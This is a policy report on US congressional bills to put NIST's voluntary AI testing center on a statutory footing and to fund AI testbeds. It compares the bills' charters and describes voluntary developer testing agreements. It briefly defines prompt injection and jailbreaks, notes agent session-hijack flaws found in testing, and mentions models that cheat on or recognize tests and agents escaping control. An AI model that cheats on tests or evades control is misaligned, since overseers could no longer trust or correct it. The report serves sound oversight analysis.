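# US bills to give a voluntary federal AI testing institute a statutory basis and to build government AI testbeds

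## The federal AI testing office and the bills written for it

The United States government has a small office that tests advanced AI systems for dangerous capabilities and security flaws. The office is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), an agency of the Commerce Department. Developers work with it voluntarily, since it has no power to demand their models. The Biden administration set it up in 2023, without an act of Congress, as the AI Safety Institute (AISI). The Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025, and since autumn 2026 it has been the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). This report calls it "the Center" throughout.

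Members of both parties have written bills that would establish the Center in statute and list its duties, while keeping its tests voluntary. Some of these bills, and other related ones, would have NIST and the Energy Department's national laboratories build testbeds. The U.S. Senate's *Future of Artificial Intelligence Innovation Act of 2026* (2026) defines a testbed as a facility or mechanism, "virtual or otherwise", equipped for rigorous, transparent and replicable testing of technologies such as AI systems. As far as the public record shows, none of these bills had become law by the start of December 2026.

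### NIST and the national laboratories

NIST is a measurement agency that Congress founded in 1901 as the National Bureau of Standards. Its staff run atomic clocks, sell reference materials that other laboratories use to calibrate their instruments, and publish technical guidance that much of American industry follows. NIST does not license products or fine anyone for ignoring that guidance. Companies have to follow a NIST standard only when something else requires it, such as a regulator's rule, a purchasing contract or a state law. Companies that would fight a regulator therefore tend to work with NIST, but NIST has little to fall back on when a company declines.

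The Energy Department's 17 national laboratories are much larger institutions, several of them descended from the wartime atomic bomb project. The federal government owns the sites, and contractors (universities, companies or partnerships of the two) run all but one. Los Alamos, Lawrence Livermore and Sandia look after the nuclear arsenal. Oak Ridge and Argonne, among others, run some of the world's fastest supercomputers for open science. The labs' computers and staff make them attractive for AI testing. Judging whether a model gives useful help with a nuclear weapon requires testers who can recognize a correct answer and are authorized to know it.

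### Three names in three years

In October 2023 President Biden signed an executive order on AI that gave NIST a set of testing tasks, and the Commerce Department created the AI Safety Institute to carry them out. The EA Crux Project's wiki entry *US AI Safety Institute* says the institute was announced at the AI Safety Summit in Britain that November and had a director by February 2024. FedScoop's *Bipartisan ‘Great American AI Act’ draft proposes new federal AI governance framework* dates the announcement to late 2024, which cannot be right if the institute already had a director. The institute's early work included testing a model jointly with its British counterpart before the model's public release.

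President Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025, on his first day back in office, but the institute remained. Five months later, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick remade it by press release as a Center, without "Safety" in its name. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* complained of censorship and regulation under the guise of national security, and promised that innovators would "no longer be limited by these standards". The Center was to be industry's main point of contact in government for testing, sign voluntary agreements with developers, and run unclassified evaluations of "demonstrable risks" such as cyberattacks and biological or chemical weapons. It was also to assess rival countries' AI systems and resist what the department called burdensome foreign regulation of American technology.

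The Center's mission changed, but less than the rhetoric about it did. The Center continued to evaluate models for security risks and published assessments of Chinese systems, including several from DeepSeek and, in 2026, Z.ai's GLM-5.2. Representative Jay Obernolte, the California Republican who has sponsored most of the House bills on the subject, has said that the office had "many of the same functions" under both administrations, according to MeriTalk, a government technology trade publication.

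The third name followed the White House's *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026), an executive order of 29 September 2026 that directs federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" and "AI" with "super intelligence" and "SI". By October ExecutiveGov, another trade outlet, was using the name CAISSI in a report on new guidance from the Center. No public notice seems to explain the renaming, but the order is the obvious cause. The duties barely changed. The list on NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* page repeats the 2025 list almost word for word, with "SI" in place of "AI" and "NIST staff" in place of NIST's Information Technology Laboratory.

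According to the text in Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order 'inaugurating era of Super Intelligence'*, the order applies to websites, reports, policy papers and "other non-statutory documents", and only as far as the law permits. This matters for the bills because a name that Congress had written into a statute would have stayed there. MeriTalk's *Trump Orders Agencies to Replace 'AI' With 'Super Intelligence'* explained that the order also asks the president's science adviser to propose, within 60 days, legislative language that defines SI and to assess whether existing statutes should change. For now, SI covers the same technologies as the statutory definition of AI.

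### What a Secretary can do without Congress

A cabinet secretary has broad power to arrange a department's offices, and the Center rests on this power alone. Lutnick dropped "safety" from its name and rewrote its list of duties without a vote in Congress. He or a successor could just as easily move its staff to another part of NIST or shut it. NIST itself is harder to change. Renaming it from the National Bureau of Standards in 1988 took an act of Congress.

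Congress can already attach conditions to the money it gives the Commerce Department, and duties that a statute assigns to NIST stay with NIST whichever office performs them. These limits protect the Center only weakly, because another office could do the work.

Obernolte made the case for a statute at a House hearing in the first half of 2026. According to MeriTalk, he called it "unhealthy" for each new administration to "spin up a brand-new agency", and argued that model evaluation gives sector regulators the tools they need. The witness, Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, agreed that Congress should codify the Center, but wanted it to concentrate on standards, which he described as what NIST is really good at. A bill that lists the Center's functions has to settle this disagreement about its purpose or leave the purpose vague.

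If a statute established the Center, Congress would have to pass another act to abolish it or to remove a duty that the law spells out. An administration that disliked the Center could still leave posts empty, ask Congress for no money, or appoint a director with little interest in testing.

### What the law already provided

Much of what the bills describe has some basis in existing law. The National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020 set up a coordinated federal program of AI research. It also added a section on AI, section 22A (15 U.S.C. 278h-1), to the statute that governs NIST. Under that section, NIST must support standards, guidelines and test methods for trustworthy AI, and produce a voluntary framework for managing AI risks, which it published in January 2023. The CHIPS and Science Act of 2022 authorized NIST to set up AI testbeds, including ones for studying how systems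 fail or succumb to attacks.

Although none of this mentions the Center, which did not yet exist, it lets NIST test AI systems and build testbeds without a new law, and NIST has done so. ExecutiveGov reported that in July 2026 NIST launched a testbed program that scores models on sequestered data, meaning test material withheld from developers so they cannot train or tune a system on it. In August the agency signed a memorandum with the Energy Department's Office of Science on AI work.

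The bills therefore matter mainly for permanence, for duties that NIST would have to carry out, and for a few powers that only Congress can grant, and less for permission to test. For example, the House Science Committee's *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 9363* (2026), which the committee took up in June, would exempt information that companies give the Center from public-records requests and let the Commerce Secretary hire a few technical experts outside the normal federal pay rules. It also instructs the Center's director to avoid unnecessarily duplicating NIST's work under section 22A, so its drafters plainly saw the overlap.

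### How a bill becomes law, and how a law gets money

Sponsors sometimes circulate a discussion draft for comment before introducing a bill; the draft has no number and no legal standing. Once a member of the House or Senate introduces the bill, it goes to the committee or committees with jurisdiction over its subjects. Most bills go no further. If the chair is interested, the committee may hold a hearing and then a markup, a meeting where members amend the bill and vote on whether to send it on. The bill then goes to the floor, where the full chamber votes on it. The other chamber must pass the same text. If it passes a different version, the two chambers negotiate a compromise and vote again. The president then signs or vetoes the bill, and two-thirds of each chamber can override a veto.

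A bill that passes one chamber can still be far from enactment, as the annual defense policy bill, the National Defense Authorization Act, shows. The House passed its version for fiscal year 2027 on 22 July 2026, according to MeriTalk's *House Passes FY 2027 Defense Policy Bill, Sends NDAA to Senate*. Eight days earlier, a Senate motion to begin debate on the measure had failed by receiving 50 votes to 46, short of the 60 needed to cut off opposition. Members still attach other legislation to the defense bill because it passes nearly every year. The AI Initiative Act of 2020 became law this way, as one division of a defense bill that Congress enacted over President Trump's veto.

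Enacting an authorization bill does not by itself provide money. An authorization is a law that creates a program and may cap its funding. An appropriation is a separate law that provides the money for a fiscal year, which runs from October to September. H.R. 9363, Obernolte's bill to codify the Center, would authorize $20 million a year, while the Center received $10 million in fiscal 2026, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. The Center received that $10 million without an authorization of its own. If the bill became law, the Center's budget would stay the same until Congress appropriated more.

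### The bills

The table covers bills that would codify the Center, build AI testbeds, or do both. It leaves out proposals that would impose requirements on developers. Bills lapse if they have not passed by the end of a two-year Congress, so the four bills from 2023 and 2024 expired in January 2025.

| Bill | Introduced | Lead sponsors | Purpose | Last action known |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TEST AI Act, S. 3162 | October 2023 | Luján (D) | Testbeds shared by NIST and the Energy Department | Lapsed, January 2025 |
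| Future of AI Innovation Act, S. 4178 | April 2024 | Cantwell (D), Young (R) | Codify the Center; create testbeds | Senate Commerce Committee approved it in 2024; lapsed, January 2025 |
| Department of Energy AI Act, S. 4664 | July 2024 | Manchin (I), Murkowski (R) | AI research and testing at the national laboratories | Lapsed, January 2025 |
| AI Advancement and Reliability Act, H.R. 9497 | September 2024 | Obernolte (R) | Codify a testing center at NIST | Lapsed, January 2025 |
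| TEST AI Act, S. 1633 | May 2025 | Luján (D) | New version of S. 3162 | Referred to Senate Commerce Committee |
| Future of AI Innovation Act, S. 3952 | 26 February 2026 | Young (R), Cantwell (D) | New version of S. 4178 | Referred to Senate Commerce Committee, 26 February 2026 |
| American Leadership in AI Act, H.R. 8516 | 27 April 2026 | Five House members | Wide AI package that includes codifying the Center | Referred to seven House committees, 27 April 2026 |
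| Great American AI Act | Discussion draft, 4 June 2026 | Obernolte (R), Trahan (D) | Wide AI package that includes the Center and testbeds | Sponsors split it into 11 bills |
| AI Security and Innovation Act, H.R. 9363 | 18 June 2026 | Obernolte (R), Foushee (D) | Codify the Center | House Science Committee approved it, 25 June 2026 |

Several rows describe the same idea under a later name. The 2024 version of the Future of AI Innovation Act left committee by voice vote, according to FedScoop's *Bipartisan Senate bill to establish AI standards, testbeds gets renewed*, which covered its reintroduction. The new text uses the administration's vocabulary. *Young, Cantwell Reintroduce Future of AI Innovation Act* (2026), from the Office of Senator Todd Young, presents the bill as in keeping with President Trump's AI Action Plan and the Commerce Department's "pro-innovation rebranding" of the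 Center. In the House, the operative section of the committee's draft for H.R. 9363 is still headed "Artificial intelligence advancement and reliability", the title of Obernolte's 2024 bill.

Neither bill uses the Center's current name. S. 3952 would establish a Center for Artificial Intelligence Standards and Innovation. The House committee's draft uses "Center for AI Security and Innovation" in its main text and "Center for AI Standards and Innovation" in the line it would add to the table of contents. If Congress enacted either bill as written, the statute would use "AI" even though the executive branch is under orders to use "SI".

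Some of the bills in the table cover much more than the Center. According to its BillTrack50 summary, the *American Leadership in AI Act* (2026) covers subjects ranging from research computing and deepfakes to whistleblower protection and teacher training, which is why it involves seven committees. The Great American AI Act was also broad. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that the 269-page draft would have gone to as many as eight committees as a single bill, so its sponsors divided it by jurisdiction. The rules for developers of the most capable models went into a separate measure, the FRONTIER Act, which the House Energy and Commerce Committee received in July.

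H.R. 9363 was referred only to the House Science Committee, which approved it a week after introduction. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reported the vote the next morning. Nothing in the package had reached the House floor by 17 September, when Obernolte told a broadband industry conference in California that the pieces could be recombined for a vote in December, as Saxena reported. The American Institute of Physics' page on H.R. 9363, *AI Security and Innovation Act of 2026* (2026), lists no action after the committee's.

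Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) noted in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that Democrats won majorities in both chambers in the November midterm elections. The new Congress convenes in January 2027. Any bill in the table that has not become law by then will lapse, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

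## Writing the institute's charter

Any sponsor who reintroduces one of these bills in 2027 can draw on three recent texts when deciding how to establish the Center. The first is the U.S. Senate bill, S. 3952. Obernolte introduced the second, H.R. 9363, as the *AI Security and Innovation Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), and the House Science Committee adopted a substitute a week later. The third is a discussion draft by Obernolte and Trahan, the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026). All three let developers refuse the Center's tests, but they differ on most other parts of the charter, including whether the Center must be part of NIST.

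| Choice | S. 3952 | H.R. 9363, committee text | Great American AI Act draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Location | NIST | NIST | Commerce Department, with no mention of NIST |
| Founder and deadline | "The Director", 90 days | Commerce Secretary through the head of NIST, 60 days | Commerce Secretary, 60 days |
| Head of the Center | No provision | Secretary appoints, through the head of NIST | Secretary appoints |
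| Listed duties | 17 | 8, one of them added at markup | 27 |
| Systems covered | AI systems in general | The Center writes a definition within 180 days | AI systems in general; a computing threshold for the rules on developers |
| Experts on special pay | A separate section on hiring | At most 15 | No cap |
| Expiry | None in the founding section | 5 years | 3 years |
| Power over companies | No new enforcement power | No regulatory, rulemaking or enforcement power | Licenses auditors, refers cases for enforcement, charges fees |

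### Where the Center sits and who runs it

S. 3952, the 2026 bill, would add the Center to NIST's governing statute, directly after section 22A, the existing section on AI. "The Director" would have 90 days to set it up. The new section opens with nine definitions but never defines "Director". The *FAIIA/AIARA Comparison Table* (2024), by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on risks from advanced technology, pointed out the same gap in the 2024 version. The nonprofit presumed that the word meant the head of NIST, but noted that the testbed section of the same bill uses "Director" for the head of the National Science Foundation. A court would have little trouble reading the word to mean the head of NIST, because the clause would sit inside NIST's own statute, but one added line would remove the doubt.

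H.R. 9363 has a longer chain of command. The Commerce Secretary would establish the Center in NIST, acting through the "Under Secretary of Commerce for Standards and Innovation", a post that does not exist. The drafters evidently meant the Under Secretary of Commerce for Standards and Technology, who also heads NIST. NIST used that title for Arvind Raman in an August announcement. The committee's substitute has the same error.

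Under the Great American AI Act draft, the Secretary would establish the Center after consulting the White House science office and the Energy, Defense and Homeland Security departments. The founding clause does not place the Center in NIST. Its director would collaborate with NIST's laboratories, but could do so whether the Center was inside NIST or outside it, so the Secretary could put it almost anywhere in the department.

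NIST gives the Center a reputation for careful measurement and some distance from regulators and intelligence agencies, but it also leaves the Center's director in a junior position. The director would report to the head of an agency with many other responsibilities, and would have to argue with much larger departments about models they want to use. H.R. 9363 allows but does not require the Secretary to study whether the Center should move to another agency of the Commerce Department or become an agency itself. The study would also recommend changes to the Center's authority and funding. It has no deadline, but if the Secretary carries it out, it must go to the House and Senate committees within 30 days. The clause does not authorize a move, so Congress would presumably have to amend the law before the Center could leave NIST.

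H.R. 9363 would require the Secretary, acting through the head of NIST, to appoint a director within three months of enactment and ensure that the person has the experience to do the job. The Great American AI Act draft has no such experience requirement. S. 3952 does not mention a director of the Center, which would leave the choice to NIST. None of the three requires Senate confirmation, sets a term of office or limits the grounds for dismissal.

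Representative Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, took another approach in the American Leadership in AI Act, the broad package he introduced in April. Under his bill, the head of NIST or a designee would direct the Center. The Senate confirms the head of NIST, so the Center could have a Senate-confirmed director, but that person would also have the full-time job of running NIST.

### What the Center would have to do

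The Senate and House bills differ on whether the Center should mainly write standards or mainly test models, the same question on which Kratsios and Obernolte disagreed. Under the Senate bill, S. 3952, the Center's mission would be to help companies and agencies develop voluntary best practices for assessing AI systems. It would catalogue existing metrics, check whether they work, and produce resources that agencies could use to run their own evaluations. It would also assess systems itself, using public information and information that companies volunteer. A consortium of companies, academics, federal laboratories and civil society groups would advise it at least four times a year.

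The later items on the U.S. Senate list have less to do with testing. The Center would develop techniques for watermarking synthetic images, examine weaknesses in the semiconductor supply chain, study how the government could use AI against fraud, and keep a list of high-priority occupations for training. Someone in government should probably do each of these things, but a small office could spend most of its year on them and still comply with the law.

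H.R. 9363 puts evaluation first. The Center would evaluate models for risks to national or economic security, including the risk that they could help with cyberattacks or with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. It would also set up a process for voluntary agreements with developers and work on security measures against seven named threats. Some are attacks on the model as software, such as malicious code hidden in the file that stores it. Others exploit the way people use the model, such as "prompt injections", which hide hostile instructions in material the model reads, and "jailbreaks", which are prompts that get it to ignore its safeguards.

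The committee reduced the Center's role in standards. As introduced, the House bill would have required the Center to publish standards and guidelines itself, after consulting AI developers. The substitute dropped both the duty and the consultation. The Center would instead support NIST's laboratories as they develop standards, and assess whether companies adopt them. This division is sensible because the laboratories already develop standards under section 22A, but the Center would depend on staff outside its control to turn its test results into guidance.

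All three texts allow the Center to examine foreign models, with varying clarity. H.R. 9363 directs it to evaluate systems from the United States and from "foreign adversaries", a term borrowed from a defense procurement statute that names China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. A French or Emirati model falls into neither group, but the director could still test it under a clause that covers "any relevant artificial intelligence system". The Great American AI Act draft also defines "foreign adversary", but it assigns the Center duties concerning a "foreign competitor", which it does not define. S. 3952 assigns no duty specific to foreign models, but its general power to assess systems with public information would cover Chinese models whose weights anyone can download.

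The draft has by far the longest list of functions. It includes most of those in the Senate bill and adds one of a different kind, running a system of private auditors. Cybersecurity Dive, drawing on the sponsors' summary, reported that large developers would have to hire a licensed auditor to check their safety procedures. The auditors would report to the Center, which could revoke their licenses and refer cases to the Attorney General. H.R. 9363 has no such auditing provisions.

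### How "safety" left the text

The U.S. Senate's *Future of Artificial Intelligence Innovation Act of 2024* (2024) would have written the name "Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute" into law. The word "safety" did not divide the parties then. Four of the bill's nine sponsors were Republicans, according to the Senate's record. The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, praised the bill in *Future of AI Innovation Act Improves Responsible AI Innovation*, quoting a research agenda that began with "system and model safety". The word "safety" does not appear in the section of the 2026 bill that founds the Center.

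Obernolte's House bills changed in the same way. His 2024 bill was meant to ensure American leadership in evaluating the "robustness, resilience, and safety" of AI systems, according to Tech Policy Press' *Nine AI Bills Pass US House Science, Space and Technology Committee*. The official title of H.R. 9363 repeats this wording without the three nouns and refers only to evaluating "artificial intelligence systems". The bill never uses the word "safety". Obernolte himself can't have found the word unacceptable, because his draft with Trahan from the same month would have the Center advise the President on the "safety, security, and assessment" of advanced AI. Lieu's bill also kept the word.

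Much of the 2024 subject matter survived under the heading of security, including tests of whether a model helps someone make a pathogen. The new wording is weaker on harm that a system causes without an attacker, for example when it pursues a goal its developers did not intend. Representative Valerie Foushee, the North Carolina Democrat who co-sponsored H.R. 9363, offered an amendment at markup to cover such harm, but withdrew it. Her *Amendment to the Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute* (2026) would have added "model misalignment" and "model sabotage" to the list of threats, along with assessments of risks to children.

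The committee adopted other amendments by voice vote that brought back part of the subject. One by George Whitesides of California added autonomous AI research and development to the risks that the Center may evaluate under its agreements, where "practicable and appropriate". Bill Foster of Illinois added standards for testing AI agents, which are systems that take a series of actions on their own toward a goal set by a user. A second amendment from Foushee covers research into why a model produces the outputs it does. Under the amended bill, a director could find the authority to study misalignment but could also avoid the subject, because no clause requires it by name.

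### Which systems count

Most of the Center's duties under H.R. 9363 concern a class of systems that the bill does not define. The introduced version gave the head of NIST, acting through the Center's director, 180 days from enactment to publish a definition of "covered frontier system" based on what the systems can do. The committee changed the term to "covered artificial intelligence system" and the test to whether a system has "national or economic security implications". Dropping "frontier" widened the class, since a small model trained only on viral genomes would not meet most definitions of a frontier model but could easily have security implications.

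The substitute also requires coordination with the White House science office, the Director of National Intelligence and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency. These agencies know things about threats that NIST does not, but coordinating with them could slow the work. If the Secretary takes the full three months to appoint a director, the director will have about three more to get several agencies to agree. The bill has no penalty for missing the deadline and no default definition if the agencies can't agree.

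The bill's process for voluntary agreements applies to a "covered entity", an organization that has shown it can develop or evaluate a covered system. Until the Center publishes the definition of a covered system, nobody can say for certain who qualifies. Testing would probably continue during a delay, because the Center could use its power to examine any system the director considers relevant, and it already has agreements that do not depend on the bill.

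The Great American AI Act draft defines a frontier model in the statute itself, as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations, counting later fine-tuning as well as the original training run. Developers can check for themselves whether a model exceeds that threshold, which is important when a law imposes duties and penalties on them. But the threshold is a poor guide to danger, and it becomes outdated as engineers find ways to get the same abilities from less computing. Congress would have to pass another law to adjust it. The case for letting the agency update the definition is stronger for a voluntary office, because a company that misjudges whether its model qualifies breaks no law.

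S. 3952 avoids the problem by applying the Center's functions to AI systems in general. It needs no deadline, but it gives the Center no guidance on what to test first.

### Staff, expiry and the limits on power

Federal pay scales top out well below what AI companies pay experienced researchers. H.R. 9363 would exempt up to 15 expert posts from those scales, with salaries capped at the amount the law sets for the Vice President.

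The cap limits appointments "under this subsection", which also contains the Secretary's general power to hire staff for the Center. Read literally, it would allow only 15 hires in total under the bill. Obernolte plainly meant the cap to cover only technical experts, since Roll Call reported that he offered an amendment to lift the cap on "critical technical experts". He withdrew the amendment after acknowledging that nobody yet knew the right number. Replacing "subsection" with "paragraph" would fix the wording.

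NIST already has authority of this kind, capped at 15 posts. H.R. 9363 would add a second set of posts for the Center alone. The Great American AI Act draft would set no cap for the Center and would remove NIST's. Lieu's bill would make a smaller change, letting NIST's authority last seven years instead of five.

The House bill would expire five years after enactment. Expiry clauses make it easier for doubtful members to vote for a new office, and they require Congress to reconsider it later. The Center could stay open after the bill expired, but it would depend on the Secretary again and would lose its special hiring power and the legal protection for companies' information. The bill does not specify what would happen to information the Center already held. If the President signed the bill at the end of December 2026, it would expire nine months before the end of fiscal 2032, the last year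 for which it authorizes money. The draft's three-year life is harder to defend, since a new office could spend much of the first year hiring.

H.R. 9363 denies the Center's director "any regulatory, rulemaking, or enforcement authority". If the Center found that a model gave dangerous help with a weapon, it could tell the developer and warn the rest of government, but it could not delay the release. The clause limits only the powers that this section confers, so another law could give the Center more power later. An agency that already regulates a product would keep its authority, but it could not use what a company had told the Center. The bill as introduced had a second set of disclaimers, including one that nothing in the bill would give regulatory authority to any other agency. The committee removed them, probably because it considered them redundant. A milder version in S. 3952 gives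 the Director no new enforcement power.

### How much to put in the charter

Supporters of a narrow charter can point to the Center's work with developers, who often give it versions of their models with the safeguards reduced or removed, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. A company's lawyers will be more comfortable with that if the Center cannot fine the company. The Great American AI Act draft would make this relationship awkward, because the Center would ask developers for voluntary access while also reviewing their audits and referring some of them for prosecution or penalties. The Center could separate the two jobs internally, but companies could reasonably question how well the separation worked.

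A related argument is that people accept NIST's measurements partly because NIST does not decide what should follow from them. An office that must judge whether a company's safety procedures are adequate, as the draft would require through its auditors, is making policy. Its next technical finding about that company will look less neutral to everyone involved.

A narrow bill is also easier to pass. The House Science Committee approved H.R. 9363 by 29 votes to 0, with members of both parties amending it. The committee's chairman, Brian Babin of Texas, supported more money for the Center but asked members to authorize it in a way that "does not undermine future progress on the bill", Roll Call reported. Babin was talking about the funding level, but the same caution would apply to new powers, which could bring in other committees and opponents who have so far had no reason to object.

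The case for a broad charter starts with how quickly AI changes. A week after H.R. 9363 was introduced, the committee had to add AI agents and autonomous research to it. By November, the Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026) was describing growing public anxiety about agents that escape their makers' control. A statute that lists one year's dangers can give a cautious director an excuse to ignore the next year's. H.R. 9363 includes three catch-all clauses among the director's duties, which help, but they permit new work without requiring it.

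The charter's breadth also affects the Center's standing within government. Both House texts would entitle its director to take part in any interagency process on AI policy that the President's office convenes, and to send assessments directly to the National Security Council. The founding section of S. 3952 has no similar provision. This access may matter more to a small office than a longer list of duties, because it would bring the Center's results to the people who decide whether to act on them.

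Adding duties without adding staff would be unwise, however. Obernolte told the committee that the money in his own bill would be too little for the Center's responsibilities. A broad charter is therefore most useful if it gives the Center a clear mandate to examine new capabilities and guarantees that the results will be considered. H.R. 9363 comes close to that. The Senate's list of duties is longer, but much of what it adds has little to do with testing advanced models.

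### Would the bill have held in 2026?

Obernolte argues that a statute would protect the Center from changes of administration. The disruption of 2026 allows a harder test, because it came within a single administration. Suppose the committee's version of H.R. 9363 had been law since the start of the year.

The autumn renaming is the easiest case. The executive order did not single out the Center. NIST's general page on AI, which dates from 2017, was retitled *Super intelligence* (2017) and last changed on 30 September, the day after the order. The Commerce Department's export promotion office was renamed from "National AI Center" to "National SI Center" on its web page. The International Trade Administration's *National SI Center* (2026), as the page is now called, still had a banner image with "AI" in its file name. If H.R. 9363 had been in force, the Center's legal name would have survived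 the order, but the department could still have used another name in public. In 2025 President Trump had officials call the Defense Department the "Department of War" as a secondary title, without changing the statute. The bill would itself have renamed the Center.

A Secretary can also change more important things than the institute's name. When the Center announced its agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May, NIST said that earlier agreements had been renegotiated to reflect the Secretary's directives. H.R. 9363 would have set a minimum list of duties but left Lutnick free to set priorities within it, as he did.

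The bill would have done very little about the more serious problem, the Center's leadership. In April the Center hired a director, and officials dismissed him within days. The Associated Press reported that his replacement resigned after a few months and that the head of NIST has been acting director since. The replacement was presumably Chris Fall, whom NIST was quoting as director by early May. H.R. 9363 would have required the Secretary to act through the head of NIST to appoint a director, which might have led to a more careful first choice, but it would not have protected that person from dismissal. In American law the power to appoint an official normally includes the power to dismiss one, unless Congress provides otherwise, and the bill doesn't. The bill also would not have forced anyone to fill the vacancy, because its three-month deadline runs from enactment and applies only to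 the first director.

Congress could add a fixed term, a deadline for filling vacancies, or a requirement to explain a dismissal to the committees in advance. It already requires presidents to give advance notice before removing an inspector general, but that precedent is discouraging because Trump removed more than a dozen in January 2025 without giving notice.

The White House's role is the hardest case to judge, partly because the evidence comes from unnamed officials. Two former officials told the Associated Press that the administration had recently asked the Center's staff to report informally to a White House office. A month earlier, CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* had relayed a report by The Information, a technology news site, that the administration planned to move three senior officials to the White House, where they would report to Kratsios and to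 Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director. A White House official attributed the move to poor coordination with the Commerce Department. Lutnick had invited Kratsios and Cairncross to help manage the Center about six months before, which would be around the time of the April dismissal, but neither article connects the invitation to the dismissal.

H.R. 9363 would have stopped the White House from absorbing the whole Center, because it would place the Center in NIST by law. The bill has no rule against lending staff to the White House or against informal instructions. In some respects it would have encouraged closer ties, by requiring the director to consult Kratsios's office on all the Center's duties and to coordinate with it on the definition of covered systems. The bill also requires an annual report to Congress that must describe those consultations. This would have given the committees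 a regular chance to ask who was directing the Center's work, though they might not have received a complete answer.

People who follow the Center disagree about whether this closeness is bad. Critics fear that officials will alter or bury findings that embarrass the industry or the President, and the Center had already stopped publishing its evaluations by August. Others told the Associated Press that nearness to the President could bring the Center more prominence and perhaps more money. They have a point, because an office the White House ignores has little effect on policy. H.R. 9363 offers a more open way to gain the same influence by guaranteeing the Center a place in interagency discussions. That clause would have given the Center's director a strong claim to a seat alongside the new Super Intelligence Force, which Trump put under Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence.

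The bill lacks protection for the findings themselves. The committee added a clause that would put the Center's publications through the same internal review as those of NIST's laboratories, but only as far as the director finds it "practicable and appropriate", and a director whom the Secretary can dismiss at will may decide against the review. Lieu's bill would go further, binding the Center to federal scientific integrity rules and letting employees, outside researchers and members of the public report violations confidentially and anonymously. A Secretary could still ignore such a report, but a staff member who saw someone in the White House change a test result could report it through an official channel instead of relying on a journalist.

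## Getting access to models by agreement

No law requires developers to give the Center access to their models, so it needs a voluntary agreement, in the form of a contract or memorandum, to test a model before its release. Biden's 2023 order required companies training the largest models to report the results of their own safety tests, but not to let the government run any. The Trump administration cancelled that requirement, according to the Associated Press article *In Silicon Valley, AI founders cheer Trump’s calls*.

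### From agreement to report

An agreement sets general terms, and the two sides work out the details of each test later, starting with its scope. Developers have a reason to want help with the national security risks that the Center concentrates on, because government testers can draw on classified knowledge that companies lack. According to NIST, the current agreements allow tests in classified settings, and staff from other agencies can take part.

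Deciding when to test is harder. If the Center tests a model early, the developer has time to fix problems but may also keep training the model, so the results could describe a version nobody will use. If the Center waits for the final version, its results will fit the product but arrive when the company is about to launch and least willing to wait. The agreements also cover tests after release, which can assess the version people use but don't make the company more willing to delay a launch.

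The developer then provides the model, most simply through a remote connection to its own servers. Afterwards the testers tell the developer what they found, and the developer decides what to change. In 2025, for example, the Center's staff found two flaws in ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that operates a computer on a user's behalf. A skilled attacker could have used them to take over the agent's session and impersonate the user on other websites. OpenAI said it fixed both within one business day. Evaluators from across government also give feedback through the TRAINS Taskforce, a group of national security experts that the Center convenes.

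The last step, publication, is optional. In late 2024 the Center and its British counterpart published joint reports on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1, which they had tested before release. By May 2026 the Center had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of models that were still unreleased, but it appears to have published reports on only a handful.

### The agreements since 2024

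Anthropic and OpenAI signed the first agreements in August 2024. The Center later renegotiated both to reflect the Trump administration's priorities, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft and xAI*. Google, Microsoft and xAI signed in May 2026. Fox Business' *Trump admin to review AI models from Google, Microsoft, xAI* instead said the earlier partnerships were with these three companies. MeriTalk's account is more likely correct, because the government had publicly announced testing agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI.

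Microsoft described its agreement in the most detail. It said the two sides would test its frontier models, assess their safeguards, and work to reduce risks to national security and public safety. It also announced a similar agreement with Britain's AI Security Institute.

NIST does not seem to have announced any further signatories by early December. The most obvious absence is Meta, which did sign the White House accord of 29 September. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord as a voluntary pact on internal controls, audits and board oversight. It is separate from the Center's agreements. Nvidia also signed it and has no known testing agreement, while Microsoft, which has one, did not sign the accord. The accord's signatories have since agreed to hire external auditors by the end of December, according to CNA's *US administration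 officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), but hiring auditors does not give the Center any access.

In November, Anthropic and OpenAI also joined eight other companies in endorsing a declaration in Paris that commits them to permit some independent testing. Google, Meta and the U.S. government had not signed it, according to BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security*.

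Outsiders cannot easily judge how much the Center's own agreements promise. Ro Khanna of California, the senior Democrat on the House select committee on the Chinese Communist Party, wrote to Lutnick on 13 August to ask why the Center had, according to press reports, removed documentation about its testing agreements (Khanna, 2026).

### What each kind of access reveals

A signature does not settle how much a tester will see. Developers can grant access at several levels, each of which supports different conclusions.

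| Access | What a tester can learn | What remains uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Public interface | What an ordinary user can get the product to do, and how easily its safeguards give way | Whether a refusal hides a dangerous ability |
| Interface with safeguards removed | What the model can do when it does not refuse | What it could do after an attacker retrained it |
| Reasoning records | How the model worked toward an answer, including signs that it cheated or recognized a test | Whether the written reasoning matches the process that produced the answer |
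| Model weights | How the model behaves after retraining, and what happens inside it as it runs | Which data and decisions shaped it |
| Developer's internal data | Whether test questions leaked into training, and how well the company controls the model in its own offices | Anything the company did not record or hand over |

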